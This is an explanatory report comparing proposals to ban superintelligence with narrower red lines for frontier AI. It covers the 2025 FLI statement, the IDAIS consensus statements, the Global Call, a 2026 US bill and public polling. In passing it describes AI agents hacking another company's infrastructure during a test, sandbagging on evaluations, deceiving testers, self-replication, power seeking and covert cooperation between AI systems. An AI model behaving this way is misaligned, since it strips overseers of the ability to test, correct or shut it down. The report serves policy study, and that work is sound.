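# Banning superintelligence or drawing red lines for frontier AI: what each proposal asks, who backs it and how well it would work

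## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some politicians have asked for limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Some want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would do nearly every kind of mental work much better than any human. Others want governments to draw red lines, which would let AI development in general continue but forbid particular things, such as an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon or copying itself without permission.

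The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the best-known list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In September 2025, a wider coalition issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on their own red lines by the end of 2026.

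The fears behind these texts are much the same. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists concerns ranging from people losing their economic usefulness, freedoms and control over events to possible human extinction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, and lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment among the risks. The proposals differ mostly in whether they would prohibit building a certain kind of system or prohibit certain acts.

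### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. By the end of 2026 it was long out of date, and a rule written for "anything more powerful than GPT-4" would apply to many ordinary products.

Today's systems also work as agents, which take a goal and carry out the steps towards it themselves. One science project that the US Department of Energy recently announced uses several AI agents to reason about what lies underground. The US government has also ordered a classified test of new models' hacking ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that superintelligence is still hypothetical, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is coming soon.

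The Future of Life Institute's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligent system would outperform the best chess players at chess, the best chemists at chemistry, the best lawyers at law and the best generals at planning a campaign. The American bill of September 2026 sets a lower bar and would count a system that merely matches humans across a broad range of tasks.

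Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which then does the same, with less human involvement each round. It might lead to superintelligence. Suppose a model chooses the experiments, writes the code and runs the training for its successor, while a hundred engineers check the work. If the successor does the same for the next model with ten engineers checking, and that model does it with none, the process is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Asking a model to fix a bug in training code is far from that, though there is no sharp line between the two. Wang, whom Giella quotes, treats unconstrained self-improvement and superintelligence as separate dangers, and finds it equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control over either.

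Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days of continuous running. People who write rules favor this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a rough guide to ability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

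A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which some rule, safeguard or halt takes effect. The United States has one for cyber capabilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told three departments to set up a classified benchmark, or standard test, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency uses the result to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer that has joined the government's voluntary framework would break its commitment if it simply released such a model. "Frontier" therefore has a narrower sense here than usual, and a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking might not qualify.

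A red line is a prohibition that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on uses and behaviours too dangerous or unethical to permit. For example, one of the IDAIS red lines prohibits any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A capability threshold can make a red line measurable, but many thresholds are much less strict than red lines. Crossing one may only require the developer to add safeguards or notify someone.

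### What a limit forbids, how long it lasts and whom it binds

A ban on superintelligence prohibits the system itself, however it is used, just as a ban on machine guns applies to one kept locked in a cellar. A company that built a superintelligence, sealed it in a laboratory and used it only for cancer research would break the ban. It would violate red lines only if the system did something they forbid, someone used it to do so, or it turned out to have an ability they exclude.

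Red lines can limit either harmful uses of AI by people or harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and the World Economic Forum (2025) includes both. In the case of mass surveillance, a use red line bars police forces and companies from watching public spaces with AI, even though the software could do it. A behaviour red line requires the developer to build the system so that it will not conduct such surveillance, even when a user instructs it to or tries to trick it. *AI governance through global red lines* compares behaviour red lines to the safety rules for nuclear plants, where the operator has to show in advance that a meltdown is extremely unlikely.

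A ban on certain behaviour can also work as a ban on certain systems. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, describes the Global Call as seeking prohibitions on what AI "may be built or used to do", which covers development as well as use. If a developer must first prove that a system will never copy itself, and cannot prove it, the system cannot be released. A strict enough red line on behaviour could in practice block the release of a whole class of systems without mentioning superintelligence.

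Limits also differ in how they end. A pause is meant to be temporary and may have a set length in months. A conditional ban has no end date and lasts until certain conditions are met. For example, the superintelligence statement would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent ban lasts until a legislature repeals it. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the American bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, explain in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set its rules.

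When a six-month pause ends, those who want more time must make the case for it, whereas under a conditional ban those who want to build must make the case for building. Writers often use the terms loosely. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called the 2025 statement a "superintelligence moratorium" in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, though the statement uses the word "prohibition".

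The proposals also differ in legal force. An open letter binds nobody. A political declaration publicly commits the governments that sign it, but one that breaks its commitment risks only its reputation, because no court will punish it. In 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement at the AI summit in Seoul, committing to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI. Binding law carries penalties, though a bill binds no one until a legislature passes it. The European Union's AI Act bans several uses of AI, including public social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct. The Global Call asks governments for an "international political agreement", which a declaration could satisfy, although a treaty would go further.

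### From the pause letter to September 2026

The first proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 31,000 people. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter cited other technologies that society had held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, which descendants would inherit.

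The request was narrower than it may sound. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The letter promised a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they had. Developers continued to train larger models anyway.

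On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement proposes no measures, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. In a later newsletter, the Center described the statement's purpose as establishing a consensus about the risks, whereas the pause letter had asked for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

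The texts that followed tried to define what should be off limits. In March 2024 the IDAIS scientists agreed on their red lines. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presented these as a means of international coordination and as a list to extend later. The Global Call came out on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and the superintelligence statement followed in October. Like the pause letter, the superintelligence statement called for development to stop, but it was aimed at a kind of system that did not yet exist and did not specify a number of months.

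Legislators and heads of government took up these demands in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September. People in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That month, Norway and Finland also led a group of heads of state and government in issuing a political declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

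### "Super intelligence" in the White House's sense

The US government also changed its vocabulary that month, which makes the news harder to read. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations and then asked followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

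The order replaces the name "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but keeps the same meaning. It borrows its definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. The executive branch's "super intelligence" therefore includes spam filters and film recommendation software, which have nothing to do with a machine that outperforms all humans.

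The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to come up with a new definition to put before Congress. Wiley Rein expects complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international technical standards.

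Official usage has already begun to drift. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that Congress will reserve the new term for a model that reaches or comes close to real superintelligence. Federal agencies use both names, sometimes on the same page, as Giella found at the State Department.

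So a headline about an agreement on "super intelligence" may not be about superintelligence. After Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Washington in September 2026, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Their governments' actual agreement on AI was to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Spelling helps a little, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the White House writes it as two. But journalists do not keep to this distinction. In the headline of Giella's article, for example, the president's rebrand is one word.

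## What does the 2025 superintelligence statement ask for?

The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would keep the work safe and under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in".

### What the sentence prohibits

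The signatories object to developing superintelligence, whether or not anyone releases it. Some press coverage missed the distinction between development and release. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely".

The difference matters because a system can do harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI agents hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI had meant to be controlled. The agents were far from superintelligent, and no customer was using them. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" on Democracy Now!, an American news programme.

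It is less clear where development begins. On a narrow reading, a company breaks the ban only when it starts training a system that would be superintelligent. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* described a much broader ban on AI work that "could lead to superintelligence", which might cover most research at the leading laboratories.

The operative sentence does not define superintelligence either. The definition, which covers "essentially all cognitive tasks", comes from the preamble's description of what companies are trying to build. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website dates to March 2026, defines it as outperforming all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at two thirds of such tasks would be superintelligent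 by the press release's definition but not by the preamble's. Neither definition includes a capability threshold or a limit on training compute, and a statute would need one.

The signatories also did not say who should impose the prohibition. Governments are the obvious candidates, but the sentence does not mention them, and it proposes no treaty, penalty or deadline. The Global Call, published a month earlier, did address governments and gave them a deadline.

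### The two conditions

The first condition requires scientists to agree that the development "will be done" safely, so they would have to judge a project before anyone had carried it out. They would presumably consider the people in charge as well as the design. A proof that superintelligence can be controlled in principle would not be enough if most scientists expected the company holding it to cut corners. Safety and control are separate requirements, so a system that behaved well but that nobody could switch off would meet only the first.

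It is unclear who would decide that a scientific consensus existed. Researchers at the AI companies know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from declaring one. Independent academics have less at stake but much less access to unreleased models. It is also unclear how much agreement would count as "broad". Suppose that 80% of AI researchers judged a plan safe and 20% thought it would probably kill everyone. That would count as a consensus on many scientific questions, but an aviation regulator would ground an aircraft over far less dissent. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, raised a further problem when he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it.

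Public buy-in is even vaguer. It might mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. The public in question might be Americans or everyone in the world. A superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Lagos and Jakarta, who can't vote there.

Still, the second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe. The public might have good reason to refuse. Even a perfectly controlled superintelligence could cause several of the harms listed in the preamble, such as mass economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties, if its controllers used it that way.

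### The argument behind it

The supporters' case starts with the companies' aim of building superintelligence, since a ban would have little point if nobody were trying to build it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes Altman describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

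The next step in the argument is that nobody can show how people would control such a system. Engineers train a modern AI model on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is opaque even to them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on monitoring and on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the remark.

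People who run AI companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, so Pachocki's admission is good evidence about the present state of the field. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Pachocki was worried about the speed of scaling and did not claim that control was impossible. Miotti goes further and sees no technical solution in sight. But the case for a conditional ban requires only that the problem is unsolved today, since the ban can end if someone solves it.

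Developers might also have no chance to correct their mistakes if a superintelligence escaped control. Software companies normally release a product, find its faults and fix them, which works as long as they can still switch the product off. In a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that humanity has been lucky so far with nuclear weapons and will not get another chance to avoid engineering its own extinction.

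Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. There are no past cases to check such a number against, but the argument does not depend on it. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which no regulator would accept from any other product.

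The supporters conclude that anyone who wants to build superintelligence should have to prove it is safe first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Drug makers already face a similar rule, since they must show that a drug is safe before selling it. The comparison is imperfect, because drug makers can first try a small dose on a few volunteers, and there may be no way to test superintelligence on a similarly small scale.

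Many signatories add that people would lose little by waiting. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both argue in Hardin's release that controllable AI tools can provide the benefits people want. This part of the case has the least evidence behind it. Nobody knows whether specialised tools would cure as many diseases as a superintelligence could, or as soon. If they would not, each year of a ban would mean deaths that a superintelligence could have prevented.

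A company that accepted all of this might still continue because it feared its rivals would. Miotti argues that even if one scientist discovered how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the discovery. This is why the supporters want a prohibition and don't think it is enough to persuade laboratories one at a time.

### Who signed

On launch day, AFP counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities among the signatories, and Engadget reported more than 800 public figures. The Future of Life Institute then opened the statement to everyone and had over 15,000 names by that evening. A Center for AI Safety newsletter soon put the total above 50,000. By about the end of October it was almost 65,000, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A later count on the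 statement's website was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Some time after late March 2026, the institute listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the number on the 2023 pause letter.

The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signatory or they have publicly declared support. The number of signatures is a reasonable measure of how far the campaign has spread, but people who seek out a petition are not a representative sample of the public.

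The early signatories are more unusual for their variety than for their number. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The scientists include Hinton, Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The political and military figures include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the singer Kate Bush and some researchers at the leading AI developers also signed.

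These people do not all want the same thing. Bengio writes in the press release about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which assumes humanity may build it one day. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control, so on his view the first condition can never hold. Moore calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The statement's wording lets someone who wants a delay and someone who wants a permanent ban sign the same sentence. Their disagreement would become visible only if scientists began to say the control problem was solved.

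### What the public thinks

The Future of Life Institute published a poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), at about the same time. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In the poll, 64% were "not bought in" to developing "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence, under current conditions. This group combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the roughly 34% who would wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they favoured normal commercial development or wanted it as quickly as possible, and a further 16% were ambiguous.

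The press release went somewhat beyond these figures. It described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, though nearly half of them wanted no superintelligence at all. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because only 5% chose to develop it as quickly as possible. The other 95% include people who were unsure and about 11% who would leave it to ordinary business.

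The poll also gives a rough idea of whether the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, could be met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who were waiting for that might support it. Together with the people already in favour and the ambiguous group, they would make up about two thirds of the public, with 30% still opposed. It is unclear whether that would count as "strong" buy-in.

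Before answering, respondents were told that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Among respondents, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. By contrast, only 37% in a March 2025 YouGov poll were concerned that AI could end the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 66% and 37% figures are compatible, since a person can consider extinction a good reason not to build something without expecting it to happen.

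People will also agree to several policies at once. In the institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although a pause would stop even slow development. Such answers are better evidence of a general wish for caution than of support for a particular law.

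The polls of 2026 fit that picture. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). This figure matches the institute's 64% only by coincidence, because someone who finds the pace too fast may want only slightly slower progress. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

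Two September polls seem to conflict. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported clear support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes both a pause and a ban. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The results most likely differ because the CBS finding was about AI in general. A voter can want ordinary AI to continue, but more slowly, and also want nobody to build a superintelligence. Sanders had also announced the bill only a week before the first poll and had not yet introduced it, so few respondents can have heard the arguments against it.

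Small changes in wording can shift the answers even within a single survey. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes, compared with 51.7% who expected valuable ones. The public would therefore seem hopeful or worried depending on which pair of questions a pollster asked.

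### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, is campaigning for the same goal but concentrates on legislators. It briefs them directly and helps their constituents write to them. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and has support from over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada.

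Miotti describes these lawmakers as calling for binding limits, "up to a ban", so some of them may want much less than a ban. A smaller group has asked for a ban outright. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter urging the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. They also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. ControlAI published the letter, and the government declined to support the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

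ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". It wants to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating such a system, and its campaign summary gives no conditions for lifting the ban. In a June 2026 essay, Miotti proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries that check on one another. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti wants this soon because checking depends on advanced AI needing rare chips and enormous data centres, and better algorithms and hardware could reduce that need within a few years.

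ControlAI drew on new events that summer to make its case. In August, Bilge and Miotti pointed out in the post *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made such assessments. On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

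Miotti's precedents give only partial support to the idea that a ban would hold. In *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) cites the recovery of the ozone layer after the world agreed to act, but by then scientists had already measured the damage and manufacturers had other chemicals to sell. The June essay relies on the precedent of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But nine countries now have them, and several built them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. A nuclear weapon can sit unused in a silo for decades, whereas a single failure would completely defeat a ban on superintelligence if Miotti is right that nobody could control one.

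## What would the narrower red lines forbid?

ControlAI wants to keep one kind of system from ever existing, whereas the scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Their meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. In a statement that appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, the participants in that first meeting asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI. In Beijing the scientists presented their five limits to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm,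 according to the organisers' own account in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

### The five Beijing red lines

Under the first red line, no AI may be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS applies this to exact copies and to the creation of other systems of similar or greater ability. An agent would clearly breach it by breaking into a rented server and starting a second copy of itself there, or by training a stronger successor without asking. A large model that trained a small one to sort email would not breach it, because the new system would be less capable.

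The word "assistance" makes this line stricter than it looks. If a company's managers explicitly approve a model designing and training its successor, but nobody helps it do so, the model still breaches the line. The line therefore forbids recursive self-improvement without human help, even when a company wants it. But the statement doesn't specify how much help is enough, so a company might claim to comply by having an engineer press a button once a week.

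*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes self-replication as one of the easier lines to define, since it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right for copying. An agent that can copy files can copy itself if it can reach its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an inspector could begin by asking where the developer keeps them. Self-improvement is harder to define, because a model that writes itself better instructions has in some sense improved itself without any training.

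The second line, against power seeking, is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". What this forbids depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". An agent that talks an employee into handing over passwords it does not need has presumably crossed the line. But an agent running an online shop also increases its power if it rents extra servers before Christmas because its owner told it to keep the site up. The essay on the OECD site suggests forbidding any action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This rule could be tested, but it would also forbid renting the servers, because it covers any substantial gain, undue or not. The essay's alternative is a list of special cases, which might work better. For instance, a regulator could let agents rent servers up to a spending limit but forbid them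 from ever giving themselves administrator rights.

Under the third line, no AI may "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. To judge whether an increase is substantial, a tester would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. A model that repeats what any university library holds adds little, but one that corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory could add a great deal. The line makes no exception for governments, so read literally, it would bar a nuclear power from using AI to help design its own warheads. The OECD essay's version for biological weapons is narrower, because it bars detailed help only to an "unauthorised user".

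The fourth line covers AI that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model that could find a hospital's weak point, break in and encrypt its records by itself would breach the line, even if it had never attacked anyone. Helping a criminal write part of a virus would not count, even if the attack cost the hospital millions, because the model would not have acted autonomously. The statement does not specify how large a loss counts as "serious", and it makes no allowance for defenders, who need much the same skills to find holes in their own networks.

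The fifth line, on deception, is meant to protect the other four. No AI should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. Regulators would rely mostly on tests to find out whether a model can help design a nerve agent, and a model could look safe by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A chatbot would not breach the line by lying to a customer about a refund or by fooling its developer once. The worst breaches would be the hardest to find, because a system that deceived its testers every time would give them no reason to suspect it.

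The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception all forbid being "able" to do something, but the statement does not explain whether safeguards count. A model may have learned enough about hacking to shut down a bank but refuse every request to do it. If "able" refers to what the model has learned, the developer crossed the line by training it. The developer complies for as long as the refusals hold if the word refers only to what users can get the model to do. The organisers' summary favours the first, stricter reading, since it says the scientists want to prohibit the development of such systems, though a developer would presumably argue for the second.

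### What Venice, Shanghai and London added

The Beijing statement would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. It also proposed that governments register large models and training runs, and that countries whose rules fell short of a global standard lose access to world markets. The third dialogue, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, developed this into a procedure.

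Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a developer would first register its model with the authorities in its own country and have it tested against early-warning thresholds set some way below the red lines. One threshold might be the ability to help with a few steps in making a dangerous pathogen. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records would check it. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model any further, which could stop a project long before release.

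The early-warning thresholds address a practical problem with absolute prohibitions by helping developers avoid discovering where a red line lies only when they cross it. The Venice scientists also accepted that tests before release would not be enough, because advanced systems will interact with users and with one another in ways that are hard to predict. Monitoring would therefore continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions that its safety case had not covered.

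At first, the international body in this scheme would only bring national authorities together and make sure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response). National regulators would still judge individual models. Over time, the body could set standards and check how countries enforced them. In the longer term, though, the statement calls for an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". That goal goes well beyond the five red lines, and a supporter of a superintelligence ban could readily endorse it.

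The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception. Its statement called for safety assurance from developers, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI systems may do, and research into systems that are safe by design. Much of this was familiar, though the word "verifiable" put more weight on limits that one country could check in another. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai scientists wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral observer, but its reading matches the organisers' summary, which describes case studies of such behaviour.

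That same week, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, announced a framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework pairs red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the Venice statement had proposed, for dangers such as self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems and secret cooperation between them. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against both. The framework is a guideline for developers with no legal force, but it shows that at least one large Chinese laboratory thought the lines specific enough to test.

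By the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the scientists were more worried about immediate attacks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some hacking capabilities previously limited to states. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating them. Most of these measures would prepare societies for AI that can already do what the Beijing lines were meant to prevent.

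### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), CHAI and The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call. The totals later passed 300 and 90. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Acemoğlu and Fry signed both this call and the superintelligence statement, so they evidently think the two are compatible.

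The text is short and does not list any red lines. It calls for limits that are "clear and verifiable", build on existing agreements and company promises, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. It asks governments to agree on these limits by the end of 2026 and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

Read literally, that gave governments 15 months to negotiate an agreement and set up the means of enforcing it. The organisers expected less. In the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they suggest that by the end of 2026 a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations could go before the UN General Assembly, or a group of willing countries could issue a ministerial statement to open talks on a treaty. Binding rules would come later in either case, so governments could take these steps by the deadline and still fall well short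 of the text the signatories endorsed.

The Call also leaves the choice of red lines open. It gives ten examples without endorsing any in particular, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This helped to gather a broad coalition, since a human rights lawyer worried about surveillance and a computer scientist worried about self-copying AI could ask for the same agreement. But governments could also satisfy the Call by agreeing to very little. For example, they could agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the American and Chinese leaders had already accepted in 2024.

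Several of the examples come from earlier documents. The one on mass surveillance and social scoring follows a nonbinding 2021 UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted. The "termination principle" comes from 2018 guidelines backed by civil society groups and would prohibit any AI system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

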